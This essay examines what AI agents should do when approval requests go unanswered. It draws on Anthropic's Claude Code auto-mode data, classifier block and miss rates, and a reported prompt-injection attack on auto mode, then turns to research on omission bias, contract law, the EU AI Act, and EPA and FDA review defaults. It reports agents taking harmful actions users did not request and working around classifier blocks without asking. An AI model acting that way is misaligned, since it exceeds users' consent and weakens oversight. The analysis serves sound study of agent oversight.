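Anthropic also looked for signs of harm in actual use. From May to June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let their data be used for training and analysis. A model rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

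Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained harm of at least that severity which the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in *auto mode*, where the classifier reviews actions instead of the user. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This is closer to real work than the tester study but weaker evidence about what caused the difference. Auto mode was optional at the time, and the people who chose it may have had different projects or habits. Anthropic also counted only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, for instance, the share with serious harm would be lower there even if the mode prevented no harm. Even so, it is hard to argue from these figures that asking a person each time strongly protects the average user.

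### Eroded oversight or a move to monitoring?

A user can supervise an agent by refusing its requests, or by letting it work and interrupting when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) tracks both habits among people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.

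More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the period from when Claude starts working until it stops.

The pessimistic interpretation is that people check every action at first and then stop, as the testers seemed to. Anthropic favours the interpretation that experienced users stop approving harmless steps but still watch the work and step in when they need to. It argues that oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters, and that rules requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

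The rise in interruptions is evidence for this second reading, since someone who has stopped paying attention can't interrupt at the right moment. But users could interrupt more often and still intervene less overall. Suppose a turn contains ten permission prompts and a new user has an independent 3 per cent chance of rejecting each one. The user then rejects something in about 26 per cent of such turns without interrupting any of them. If the same user later approves everything automatically and interrupts 9 per cent of turns, interruptions have risen, but the share of turns in which the user stops anything has fallen from 26 to 9 per cent.

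Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections; in 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much; and in 7 per cent, the user had received enough help to continue alone. Some of these interruptions probably stopped harmful actions, but many were ordinary project management. Neither the interruption rate nor the approval rate shows how many harmful actions got through.

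Comparing new users with experienced ones is also a problem because people who dislike the product leave. Anyone who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions by the time of publication averaged about five a day, which is not typical. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. New users started with manual approval by default, so some of the change may reflect people finding the settings they already wanted.

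A separate analysis of requests sent through Anthropic's programming interface fits the pessimistic reading slightly better. Claude judged that a person was involved in some way in 87 per cent of tool calls for the simplest tasks, but only 67 per cent for complex ones such as writing a compiler. People may be less involved in complex tasks because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, rather than because they are careless. But these tasks are also the hardest to check afterwards.

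The two readings have different implications for unanswered requests. Someone who watches and interrupts is managing by exception, since the agent continues unless they object. This can work well while they are at the screen. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch a terminal for that long. If the user goes to lunch, the agent carries on unmonitored, whereas a manual prompt would at least have stopped it at the next command that needed approval.

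### Auto mode becomes the shipped setting

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an option for people who would otherwise switch off the approval prompts. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic also stopped charging users on these plans for the extra computing that the classifier needs. According to Anthropic, users who had chosen a different default might be asked once whether to switch, and nothing would change for those who kept a pinned default or whose team administrator had set one. Enterprise customers and people using Claude through cloud providers still had to turn auto mode on themselves.

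The change has since spread. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions from version 2.1.283. That version was out by 28 September, when *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described it. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that the following week auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans.

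Auto mode doesn't ask the user to approve most actions, so it isn't treating silence as approval. Anthropic explains that Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review, but sends most other actions, including shell commands, to a classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. It first runs a quick check that errs on the side of blocking, then reasons more carefully about any action the check flags.

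If the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the task. In the few cases where the classifier keeps blocking actions, Claude Code still halts. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user, or stops if it is running without a user interface.

This could make halting much less wasteful. In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Suppose an agent takes a million actions and 1,000 of them are harmful. If those rates held, the classifier would block 830 harmful actions and about 4,000 harmless ones. If nobody answered, the system would therefore stop about 4,000 harmless actions, compared with 999,000 if it halted every action. People would also have a better reason to read each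 request, because about one in six blocked actions would be harmful, compared with one in 1,000 of all actions. In practice, Claude often responds to a block by trying another route without asking, so the user would not see most of these blocks.

The other 170 harmful actions would run without the user being asked. The 17 per cent is a rough estimate based on only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic took some of those cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action, so people had caught those in ordinary work. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

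In the same post, Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. By August it was recommending the mode as the default because the typical user doesn't review that carefully. But a default applies to everyone who doesn't change it, so a careful reviewer who doesn't notice the switch gets weaker protection from the kinds of mistake they used to catch. In August, Anthropic still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

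Outsiders have also found weaknesses. Before the August switch, a company hired by Anthropic tried 720 times to hijack recent Claude models in auto mode by hiding malicious instructions in content the models read. None of the attempts succeeded. Less than two weeks after the switch, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that he said worked 80 per cent of the time. Both results can be true, because an attacker can look for methods that a fixed set of tests left out.

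Anthropic has a commercial interest in these comparisons. It says auto mode allows longer uninterrupted work and reports that adopters on its business plans produce about 25 per cent more code submissions, though those adopters chose the mode themselves. It also designed the classifier, selected the measures and decided what to publish. Independent replication would therefore be useful, especially for the tester study, although that study's result is too lopsided for modest bias to reverse. A replication could also vary the timeout default to test whether people refuse more dangerous commands when the agent has to wait for them. Anthropic's figures don't include how many prompts went unanswered, so even the penalty-default theory's basic prediction, that halting makes people respond, remains untested for agents.

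## Who is responsible when silence lets an action go ahead?

Whether people answer an agent's request may also depend on who will be blamed afterwards. An approval identifies who allowed the action, but when nobody replies, it is unclear whether anyone decided at all. Feeling responsible, being blamed and being legally liable are also separate things. An approver may feel no responsibility for a request they never saw, yet other people may blame them for missing it, and a court may make their employer pay damages regardless.

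Suppose an agent that handles a company's invoices asks the bookkeeper to approve a €20,000 payment to a supplier. The bookkeeper is on a long flight, and the request times out after four hours. The finance director chose the timeout rule, which determines whether the agent then makes the payment (proceed-by-default) or withholds it (halt-by-default). A software vendor made the agent. If the result is bad, the bookkeeper, the finance director and the vendor each have a defence, and the strength of each defence depends partly on how people judge harm that comes from doing nothing.

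### Blame for doing nothing

*Omission bias* is the tendency to judge causing harm as worse than letting the same harm happen. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, gave 57 students stories about people who want something bad to happen. In one, a tennis player, John, knows that an ingredient in the house salad dressing will make his opponent ill. In some endings John recommends the dressing, and in another the opponent orders it himself and John says nothing. Sixty-five per cent rated John's silence as less immoral than his recommendation, and one student rated it as worse. In a second story, a witness to a road accident either lies to the police or says nothing and lets them charge the wrong driver, and 68 per cent judged the silence more leniently than the lie.

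John wants the same result in every ending. A further experiment made this clearer, because John is about to recommend the dressing when his opponent orders it. Of the 33 people who agreed that his intention was the same either way, ten still thought his silence was less immoral than recommending the dressing, and none thought it was worse. The bias was less common than before, although the researchers had also changed how they asked the question.

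Most people who showed the bias explained it by saying that John did more to cause the illness when he spoke. They also tended to excuse harm that would have happened even if the person had not been there. In another story, a soldier who wants to miss a radio message can leave an antenna pointing the wrong way or stay standing where he blocks it. Both are omissions, but 14 of 27 participants thought blocking the antenna was worse.

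A timeout default decides what happens when the approver is absent. If an agent proceeds on silence, a payment would go out even if the company had never hired a bookkeeper to approve it, so a bookkeeper who ignores the request commits the kind of omission that people excuse most easily. The same applies if the agent halts on silence, because the payment would also not go out without a bookkeeper.

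Critics suspected that the bias depended on the students having compared the endings side by side. Jamison, Yay and Feldman therefore repeated the experiment in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (2020) with 313 people who each saw only one ending per story. Participants rated actions as more immoral than omissions, with an effect size (d) of 0.45 in the tennis story and 0.47 in the other. A d of 0.45 means the average rating of an action was harsher than about two-thirds of the ratings of an omission. Participants also awarded the victim more money after an action. They thought the person who stayed silent had intended the harm less than the one who acted, even though the tennis story states John's motive.

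*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021) pooled 21 samples and found an average effect of the same size, 0.45, with a wide interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for people's own decisions. Some tests suggested publication bias, but the effect remained after most corrections for it.

The bookkeeper may not benefit much from this leniency. In three experiments reported in *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions*, Haidt and Baron (1996) varied whether the people in a story were friends or strangers, and equals or superior and subordinate. The gap between how people judged acts and omissions was larger in roles that carry little responsibility. Someone whose job is to approve payments has a clear duty to look at them, so their silence probably carries more blame than a bystander's. But Willemsen, Newen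 and Kaspar (2018) point out that researchers had not yet systematically tested how social roles affect moral judgements.

### Letting a timer run out

People can also exploit the leniency shown to omissions. DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011), in *The Omission Strategy*, tested this with 225 people recruited online, who played a game in pairs. One player, the owner, had a dollar, and the other, the taker, had 15 seconds to take either 10 or 90 cents of it. The taker knew that if time ran out, a computer program would give them 85 cents and leave the owner with nothing. The other 15 cents would disappear, so both players would do worse than if the taker had taken 90 cents.

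In some games a third person could then deduct up to 30 cents from the taker at no cost to themselves. Players read the rules beforehand and had to pass a quiz on them, but takers did not learn the exact amounts they could take until the timer started.

| What the taker did | Taker gets | Owner gets | Share of takers, no punisher | Share of takers, with punisher | Average deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
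| Took 10 cents | 10¢ | 90¢ | 8% | 3% | 2.8¢ |
| Took 90 cents | 90¢ | 10¢ | 64% | 46% | 20.8¢ |
| Let the timer run out | 85¢ | 0¢ | 28% | 51% | 14.4¢ |

The threat of punishment nearly doubled the share of takers who let the timer run out. After the average deduction, letting it run out left a taker with 70.6 cents, slightly more than the 69.2 cents left after taking 90. A second experiment with 186 people added the option of an even split, and the share who let the timer run out rose from 21 per cent without a punisher to 49 per cent with one.

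In a follow-up to the first experiment, takers could get the 85 cents only by choosing it. Six per cent chose it when there was no punisher, and 15 per cent when there was one, a difference that chance could explain. Punishers deducted 29.9 cents for this choice, about twice as much as when the timer had produced the same result.

Punishers rated the timeout as less wrong than deliberately taking 90 cents, at 4.3 versus 5.5 on a seven-point scale. Owners rated them 4.4 and 4.6, with no reliable difference between the two. DeScioli and colleagues suggest that victims care about what they lost, while bystanders also care about how it happened.

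They concluded that people choose omissions strategically, to avoid blame. Jonathan Baron, who worked on the 1991 study, disagreed in a blog post, *Is the act-omission distinction strategic?* (2011). Punishers may have been lenient because they doubted that the taker meant any harm, since a timer can also run out when someone is distracted, confused or unable to decide. The experiments did not check this. Baron also pointed out that people show omission bias when they have no punishment to fear, and even in decisions about vaccination, where others are more likely to blame them for doing nothing.

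His objection matters for the theory of omission bias, but it makes the game a better model of an agent's timeout, because an unanswered approval request is ambiguous in the same way. A more serious problem here is that takers who might be punished had more to think about in the same 15 seconds, so some of the extra timeouts may have come from slow decisions rather than deliberate ones. The first experiment also had only about 90 takers, so the true size of the increase is uncertain.

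If approvers do use silence to avoid blame, some requests will go unanswered under either timeout rule. A bookkeeper who doubts an invoice could let the request expire rather than be on record as approving or rejecting it. The payment would then go out if the AI proceeds on silence, but not if it halts. Fear of blame would therefore make halting less effective at getting people to respond than predicted, but halting would still stop the actions they left unanswered.

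The leniency toward inaction depends on there being no evidence of a decision. *The omission effect in moral cognition* (2011) describes experiments in which someone could have saved a person from death but instead pressed a button that plainly had no effect. Participants judged them as harshly as someone who had directly caused the death. In *Fun With Causality and Morality*, Robert Kurzban, who worked on the study, describes a case where a train is heading for a person on the track and somebody in the control room presses a dummy button labelled "Maintain Route". Participants wanted the button-presser jailed for about 22 years, the same as someone who diverted a train into a person, but wanted only a few years for someone who pressed nothing.

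An agent's log can contain the same sort of evidence. If it shows that the bookkeeper opened the request and closed it again before the flight, colleagues may treat the silence as a decision, which makes a false record especially unfair. Cursor's timeout bug generated a message that the user had skipped a question they had never touched. A similar line in a payment log could make an absent bookkeeper look as guilty as the person who pressed "Maintain Route".

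### The feeling of having caused something

An approver who does answer may still feel that the agent was responsible. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, asked 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in flying, to supervise a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft appeared in its path, avoiding it meant choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to carry it out. The participant did all three steps at the lowest of four levels of automation. The computer chose the heading at the second level and also set the wheel at the third. It did all three steps at the highest level, while the participant only watched.

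At the end of each block of nine trials, participants rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. After each trial, they also estimated the time between the command and the message reporting whether the manoeuvre had worked. This estimate is an indirect measure of *sense of agency*, the feeling of controlling an action and its effects. It relies on *intentional binding*, the tendency to perceive the time between one's own movement and its effect as shorter when the movement is voluntary. A longer estimate therefore suggests a weaker sense of agency.

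The estimates grew longer and the ratings fell with each increase in automation, although the real delays were the same at every level. The estimates changed reliably at delays of 1.5 and 2.25 seconds, but not at the shortest delay, 0.75 seconds.

Pressing the button after the computer has chosen and set the heading is much like approving an agent's request. Participants who did this felt more strongly that they had caused the manoeuvre than when they only watched, but less strongly than when they chose the heading themselves. An approver who clicks yes will therefore probably feel some responsibility, and more than one who watches a countdown expire. However, the study is small, and the people who only watched could not veto the manoeuvre. They also had no keypress to time from, so they judged the interval from a light and a sound.

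Delegation may further weaken people's sense of agency. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of how people interact with machines, cites an experiment in which commanders who coerced others into acting felt less agency than when they acted themselves. People who give an agent a task and then approve its steps have some distance from the result, both because they delegated the task and because they only approve the steps. Whether this distance makes them review less carefully is unknown. Berberian and colleagues left it to future research whether people perform better when they feel more in control.

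### When the payment goes wrong

Suppose the agent proceeds on silence and the €20,000 goes to a fraudster who had copied a real invoice and changed the bank details. The bookkeeper can say they never saw the request and the payment would have gone out with or without them. That is a good defence unless their job included arranging cover for absences. The director can't use it, because they acted by choosing the rule. Their best defence is that the rule had saved time on hundreds of correct payments. The vendor can say that it offered both rules and the company picked this one.

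The defences change if the product shipped set to proceed on silence and the director never opened the settings. The bookkeeper didn't answer and the director didn't change the setting, so both can claim to have done nothing. Only the vendor made an active choice, and it will say that any customer could have changed the setting. The company has then lost €20,000, although nobody there approved the payment or chose the rule that let it through.

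Now suppose the agent halts on silence and the invoice is genuine. The bookkeeper is absent, as before, and the supplier, a small haulage firm, can't pay its drivers on Friday because the money hasn't arrived. The director can truthfully say that the company doesn't pay invoices without approval, and the vendor can truthfully say that the product worked as designed.

People will probably blame the company less for this than for the payment to the fraudster. Nobody moved any money, the payment would have failed to arrive even if nobody had been involved, and people can also blame the haulage firm's thin reserves. The harm is also harder to see, because a missed payment, unlike a wrong one, doesn't appear on the bank statement and leaves at most a line in the agent's log. The drivers may see it differently, as the owners did in the timer game.

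This imbalance could lead the director to choose the wrong rule. In the earlier example of 20 harmful requests in 1,000, halting is worth it only if a harmful action does more than 49 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one. Suppose the director expects full blame for damage from wrong payments but only half as much for the same damage from missing ones. Halting then looks worthwhile to the director once the ratio exceeds 24.5. Between 24.5 and 49, halting is safer for the director but does the company and its suppliers more harm than it prevents.

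Whoever sets the rule faces pressure to let the agent proceed instead when the people who suffer from halting can complain to them directly. Claude Code users complained to Anthropic that their long jobs had stalled, and Anthropic made questions time out after 60 seconds. The haulage firm's drivers can't make such a complaint because they don't know that the agent exists.

### Blame for the nearest person

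Halting can also lead to a wrong payment. The bookkeeper might open the fraudulent request on a phone at the departure gate, glance at the familiar supplier's name and press "approve". The approval is then recorded under the bookkeeper's name, so anyone who investigates will find the bookkeeper first.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people in this position can be held morally and legally responsible when an automated system they barely controlled fails. The paper calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because taking the blame protects the system at the person's expense.

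One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve opened as intended, then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted.

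Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that the headlines hid the part other people had played. Designers had built a control room that misled its users. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident and had kept the reactor running. She chose cases in which the operators took much of the blame, so her article doesn't show how often this happens.

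An approval prompt can put a user in a similar position. The agent has read the invoice and the related emails, while the bookkeeper sees only a name, an amount and two buttons. In Anthropic's experiment, 86 per cent of the testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so many careful employees would probably have approved the payment too. Requiring approval can therefore make a person take the blame for an agent's mistakes when they had little ability to prevent them.

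A right to object can have the same effect. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed a woman crossing an Arizona road. The safety driver's job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, and Elish noted that she might face charges of vehicular manslaughter. Her alleged failure was an omission, which suggests that omission bias offers little protection to someone whose job is to step in, consistent with Haidt and Baron's finding about responsible roles. A bookkeeper who has four hours to veto an AI's action has a similar job, even if they are on a plane the whole time and can't respond.

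### Silence in contract law and the EU AI Act

Courts have long been reluctant to treat silence as consent. In the English case *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), a man offered to buy his nephew's horse and wrote that he would consider it his if he heard nothing more. The nephew didn't reply, although he wanted to sell and told his auctioneer to keep the horse out of a sale. The auctioneer sold it by mistake, and the uncle sued him. The uncle lost because the nephew had never told him that he accepted the offer. The Vienna Convention applies the same rule to international sales.

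The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, lists exceptions in which silence counts as acceptance. One applies when earlier dealings make it reasonable to expect someone who objects to say so. Another applies when someone accepts the benefit of services after having a chance to refuse them, knowing that the provider expects payment. The parties can also agree beforehand that silence will count as acceptance.

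These rules apply only by analogy, because an agent's approval request is usually a message within one organisation. A company that deliberately sets its agent to pay when nobody replies has in effect agreed beforehand, and would probably struggle to argue that the payment was unauthorised. A default that the customer never noticed is more like the uncle's letter, since the vendor has announced what the customer's silence will mean. But the vendor's terms of service may say that the customer agreed to the default, and a court would have to decide how much weight to give that.

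The European Union's AI Act regulates oversight more directly, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires the makers of these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which is close to complacency. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

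Article 14 sets no general rule for what happens when the overseer doesn't respond. A veto window gives someone the power to stop the system, but it is hard to call the oversight effective if that person is asleep. The act does require halting for one use, identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people have confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

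These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers the uses the act lists, including recruitment, and the later one covers AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. An agent that pays a company's invoices is probably not high-risk. Even where Article 14 applies, it does not settle who bears a loss, so the company, the haulage firm and the vendor would have to look to their contracts and national law.

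## What happened where institutions changed what silence means

The AI Act doesn't specify what happens when an overseer fails to respond, but many regulators, software projects and office administrators have written rules for requests that go unanswered past a deadline. Some regulators have changed whether silence counts as approval or refusal, which is the closest real parallel to changing an agent's timeout default and seeing how reviewers react.

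| Case | Time to answer | If the reviewer stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| New chemicals in the US, until June 2016 | 90 days | The company may start production |
| New chemicals in the US, since June 2016 | 90 days | The company must wait |
| Drug trials in the US | 30 days | The trial may start |
| Drug sales in the US | Usually 6 or 10 months | The company must wait |
| Service licences in the EU | Fixed in advance by the authority | The applicant has the licence, with exceptions |
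| Apache software projects | Usually 72 hours | The proposal goes ahead |
| Microsoft Entra access reviews | Chosen by an administrator | Chosen by an administrator |

### New chemicals in the United States

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it makes or imports a new chemical. *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, the GAO, describes how the effect of the agency's silence changed. At first, a company could start production 90 days after filing its notice unless the agency found an unreasonable risk and acted to prevent it. Since 22 June 2016, the company has had to wait until the agency makes a finding about the chemical's risk and imposes any restrictions that the finding requires. Congress kept the 90-day limit, but if the agency has made no finding by then, the default is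 now to halt rather than proceed.

Under the old rule, EPA usually stayed silent. According to its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, it made a formal finding on about 20 per cent of submissions and dropped the other 80 per cent from review, which let the chemicals go to market. Michal Freedhoff, who helped negotiate the reform and later ran the EPA office responsible for it, gave two reasons in the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *A Legislative Hearing to Examine a Discussion Draft* (2026). Sometimes staff were reasonably confident that a chemical was safe, and sometimes the 90 days ran out before they could act. The 80 per cent figure combines the two, so it doesn't show how often silence meant that an expert had reviewed the chemical and was satisfied.

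After the switch, reviews slowed. GAO found that from 2017 to 2022, the agency typically finished fewer than 10 per cent of its chemical reviews within 90 days. In 2018 it finished 3 per cent in that time, and 89 per cent took more than 180 days. A tenth of the notices that companies filed in 2018 were still under review in May 2022.

The EPA nevertheless considers almost all of these deadlines met. Its regulations let an applicant suspend the 90-day clock, and nearly every applicant with a slow review has agreed to do so. The agency found only 22 reviews since 2016 that ran over without a suspension, 20 of them by a week or less. Applicants probably agree because the EPA could impose stricter limits or demand more testing if it had to decide immediately.

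The reform also applied to chemicals already under review. *EPA Confirms It Will Regulate Most New Chemicals*, a law firm's commentary, reports that the agency restarted 334 pending reviews, and that the queue grew to about 600 by January 2017 before falling to about 150. If the agency received about 600 notices a year and took exactly 90 days to review each, about 150 chemicals would be in the queue at any time. The 334 reviews pending on the day of the switch therefore suggest that many were already late under the old rule.

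The queue later grew again. The American Chemistry Council, an industry group, counted 204 pending notices in January 2021, 361 in June 2023 and 446 in January 2026. Of those 446, 307 had been waiting for at least a year. Some of the delay comes from applicants. In April 2025, 136 of the 427 pending notices were waiting for the applicant to supply information or sign an order.

Waiting harms companies and possibly public health. In a survey by SOCMA (2026), a manufacturers' association lobbying for faster reviews, 70 per cent of respondents said they had cancelled projects because of regulatory delays. Industry representatives told GAO that new chemicals are typically safer than the ones they replace, so a slow review can prolong exposure to an older hazard. An environmental health group replied that Congress wanted chemicals thoroughly evaluated before they enter the market, and that speed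 is the wrong measure of success.

### How much did the change of default explain?

Besides changing what silence means, the reform required the EPA to make a formal finding on every chemical and to issue an order when it had too little information to judge the risk. Congress left the programme's funding roughly level for six years. A before-and-after comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of the default, but the agency's yearly figures give some clues. The table covers full notices, which concern new chemicals, new microbes and significant new uses of existing chemicals. US fiscal years start in October of the previous calendar year.

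| Fiscal year | Notices received | Allowed without restrictions | Restricted or barred | Withdrawn | Total completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 450 | 80 | 277 | 128 | 485 |
| 2018 | 413 | 42 | 151 | 69 | 262 |
| 2019 | 202 | 267 | 81 | 54 | 402 |
| 2020 | 194 | 177 | 93 | 49 | 319 |
| 2021 | 237 | 79 | 57 | 48 | 184 |
| 2022 | 229 | 34 | 83 | 30 | 147 |
| 2023 | 200 | 20 | 86 | 39 | 145 |
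| 2024 | 192 | 40 | 142 | 34 | 216 |

Completed reviews fell from 402 in 2019 to 145 in 2023, although the default did not change. From 2021 to 2023 the agency received 666 notices and completed 476, so the backlog grew by about 190. The default makes an undecided chemical wait, and the agency's speed determines how long.

After the reform, the EPA went from making findings on 20 per cent of submissions to making them on all of them, but the yearly number of findings rose only to about one and a half times its earlier level because companies filed fewer notices. According to EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*, companies filed an average of 617 notices of new chemicals a year from 2010 to 2015. From 2019 to 2024 the average was 179. Findings on a fifth of the earlier notices come to about 123 a year, compared with 179 for findings on all the later ones. The EPA's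 estimate that the reform increased its workload about fivefold would be right if companies had kept filing at the same rate.

In 2022 and 2023 the agency made 117 and 106 findings, slightly fewer than this estimate for the old system, so halting on silence did not lead to more decisions than before in those years. The main difference was that chemicals without a decision used to go to market and now wait. The estimate is rough, because 20 per cent is a long-run average and a finding may take more work than it once did.

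It is unclear how much the reform contributed to the fall in filings. Notices of new chemicals dropped from 371 in 2018 to 178 in 2019, when the standard fee rose from $2,500 to $16,000, but filings had also fallen before the fee went up. Richard Engler, a chemist who testified for a coalition of manufacturers at the Senate hearing, said many members had abandoned the American market because reviews were unpredictable. If reviews are slow and uncertain enough, people stop making requests, and a count of approvals and refusals doesn't include the requests they never made.

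Notices about genetically modified microbes came under the same rule at the same time. According to GAO's figures, the agency finished between 62 and 97 per cent of these reviews within 90 days in every year from 2016 to 2022. It received only a few dozen notices a year and restricted only one in the whole period. Microbes may be easier to assess, but these reviews show that halting by default doesn't necessarily cause long delays.

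Staff shortages are a more likely cause of the delays. The office that reviews new and existing chemicals had 305 full-time equivalent staff in fiscal 2022, but the agency estimated it needed 374. Every review depends on human health assessors, and in June 2022 the new chemicals division had two of them for about 500 notices and exemption applications a year, or roughly one per assessor per working day. Contractors drafted parts of the assessments. The agency also had to redo work when companies sent information late. At the 2026 hearing, Freedhoff said the office had about 40 fewer people than at the end of the Biden administration, when it had roughly 360.

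The EPA has sped up some reviews without changing the default. It announced that after several changes to its procedures, it had completed 106 risk assessments in two months for chemicals made in low volumes (EPA, 2025).

### Restrictions and errors

The EPA restricts far more chemicals than it used to, but the size of the increase depends on the starting point. EPA's *Summary of Accomplishments* reports that about 10 per cent of the 32,000 notices filed by September 2004 led to restrictions, further testing or withdrawal. The agency had already become stricter before the reform. From 2013 to 2015, consent orders and rules on new uses amounted to about 28 per cent of the notices that companies didn't withdraw. That figure is approximate because the agency often issued a rule in a later year than the notice it addressed.

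Engler put the current share at 85 to 90 per cent. Bergeson & Campbell, the law firm where he works, gives 84 per cent for fiscal 2025. The EPA's table seems to show fewer restrictions, especially in 2019 and 2020, partly because a chemical can count as unrestricted even when a separate rule requires companies to notify the agency before using it in a new way.

Part of this increase may be defensive. Before the reform, officials who had doubts but no proof could let the 90 days run out. Now an official who allows a chemical without restrictions has to state that it is "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk, and could be blamed if that proves wrong. Engler complained that the agency wants something like 99 per cent confidence before saying so, but he represents companies that want fewer restrictions. Officials may also be applying the law as Congress intended.

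Political priorities matter as well. Companies can apply for an exemption that gives them a shorter review if they plan to make only small amounts of a chemical or expect very low exposure. The agency denied none of the 309 exemption applications it completed in fiscal 2019, but 119 of 304 in fiscal 2022, under a different administration. The default was the same in both years, so it cannot explain the increase in denials.

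These figures don't show how often either rule led to a wrong decision. A restriction may have prevented an illness or burdened a harmless product, and a chemical that reached the market before 2016 because the regulator did not respond may have been safe. To compare the two rules, researchers would need to follow similar chemicals for years after they reached the market. The reform stopped unreviewed chemicals from entering the market, but it is unknown how much harm this prevented.

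Congress is now considering another change. At the March 2026 hearing, Senator Alex Padilla objected that parts of a draft bill would let chemicals onto the market because an understaffed agency had missed a deadline. Freedhoff compared this with the 1976 law. In JD Supra's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review*, lawyers who read the draft found only one such route, for chemicals under a special stewardship plan. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse asked whether companies might benefit from delaying. When silence means yes, an applicant can answer the regulator's questions slowly until the deadline passes. An AI agent could unintentionally have the same effect by sending a request so vague that the user spends the whole veto window trying to understand it.

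### Drug trials and drug sales

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses both rules for the same product. A company that wants to test a new drug on people applies to the FDA, and the trial may begin after 30 days unless the agency puts it on hold. To sell the drug later, the company must wait for the agency's approval, however long that takes.

Lapteva and Pariser (2016), in *Investigational new drug applications*, found that the FDA put about 9 per cent of applications on hold in a one-year sample. Reviewers evidently look at these applications, so most of the silence probably reflects a decision not to object. There are other safeguards too, since an independent ethics board has to approve the trial, it usually starts with few participants, and the FDA can stop it after it has begun. Once a drug is on sale, by contrast, many more people take it, and rare side effects may go unnoticed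 for years.

Drug sales could once begin without the FDA's explicit approval, as drug trials can. Under a 1938 law, an application to sell a drug took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In September 1960, the company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety data inadequate and declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. She did this repeatedly until doctors in Europe connected the drug with severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962. Later that year, Congress required the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold.

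Kelsey's case shows that a good reviewer can make proceed-by-default work, but she needed a way to get more time. A veto window that offers only "stop" or silence would force a doubtful reviewer to reject an action they merely want to understand. Suspending the clock serves a similar purpose at the EPA, where the default is to halt on silence.

The FDA also shows that a deadline can affect decisions even when silence doesn't mean yes. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to fund faster reviews, and the agency has accepted targets in return. If it misses a target, the drug stays off the market. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reported in 2008 that the agency promised to decide 90 per cent of applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

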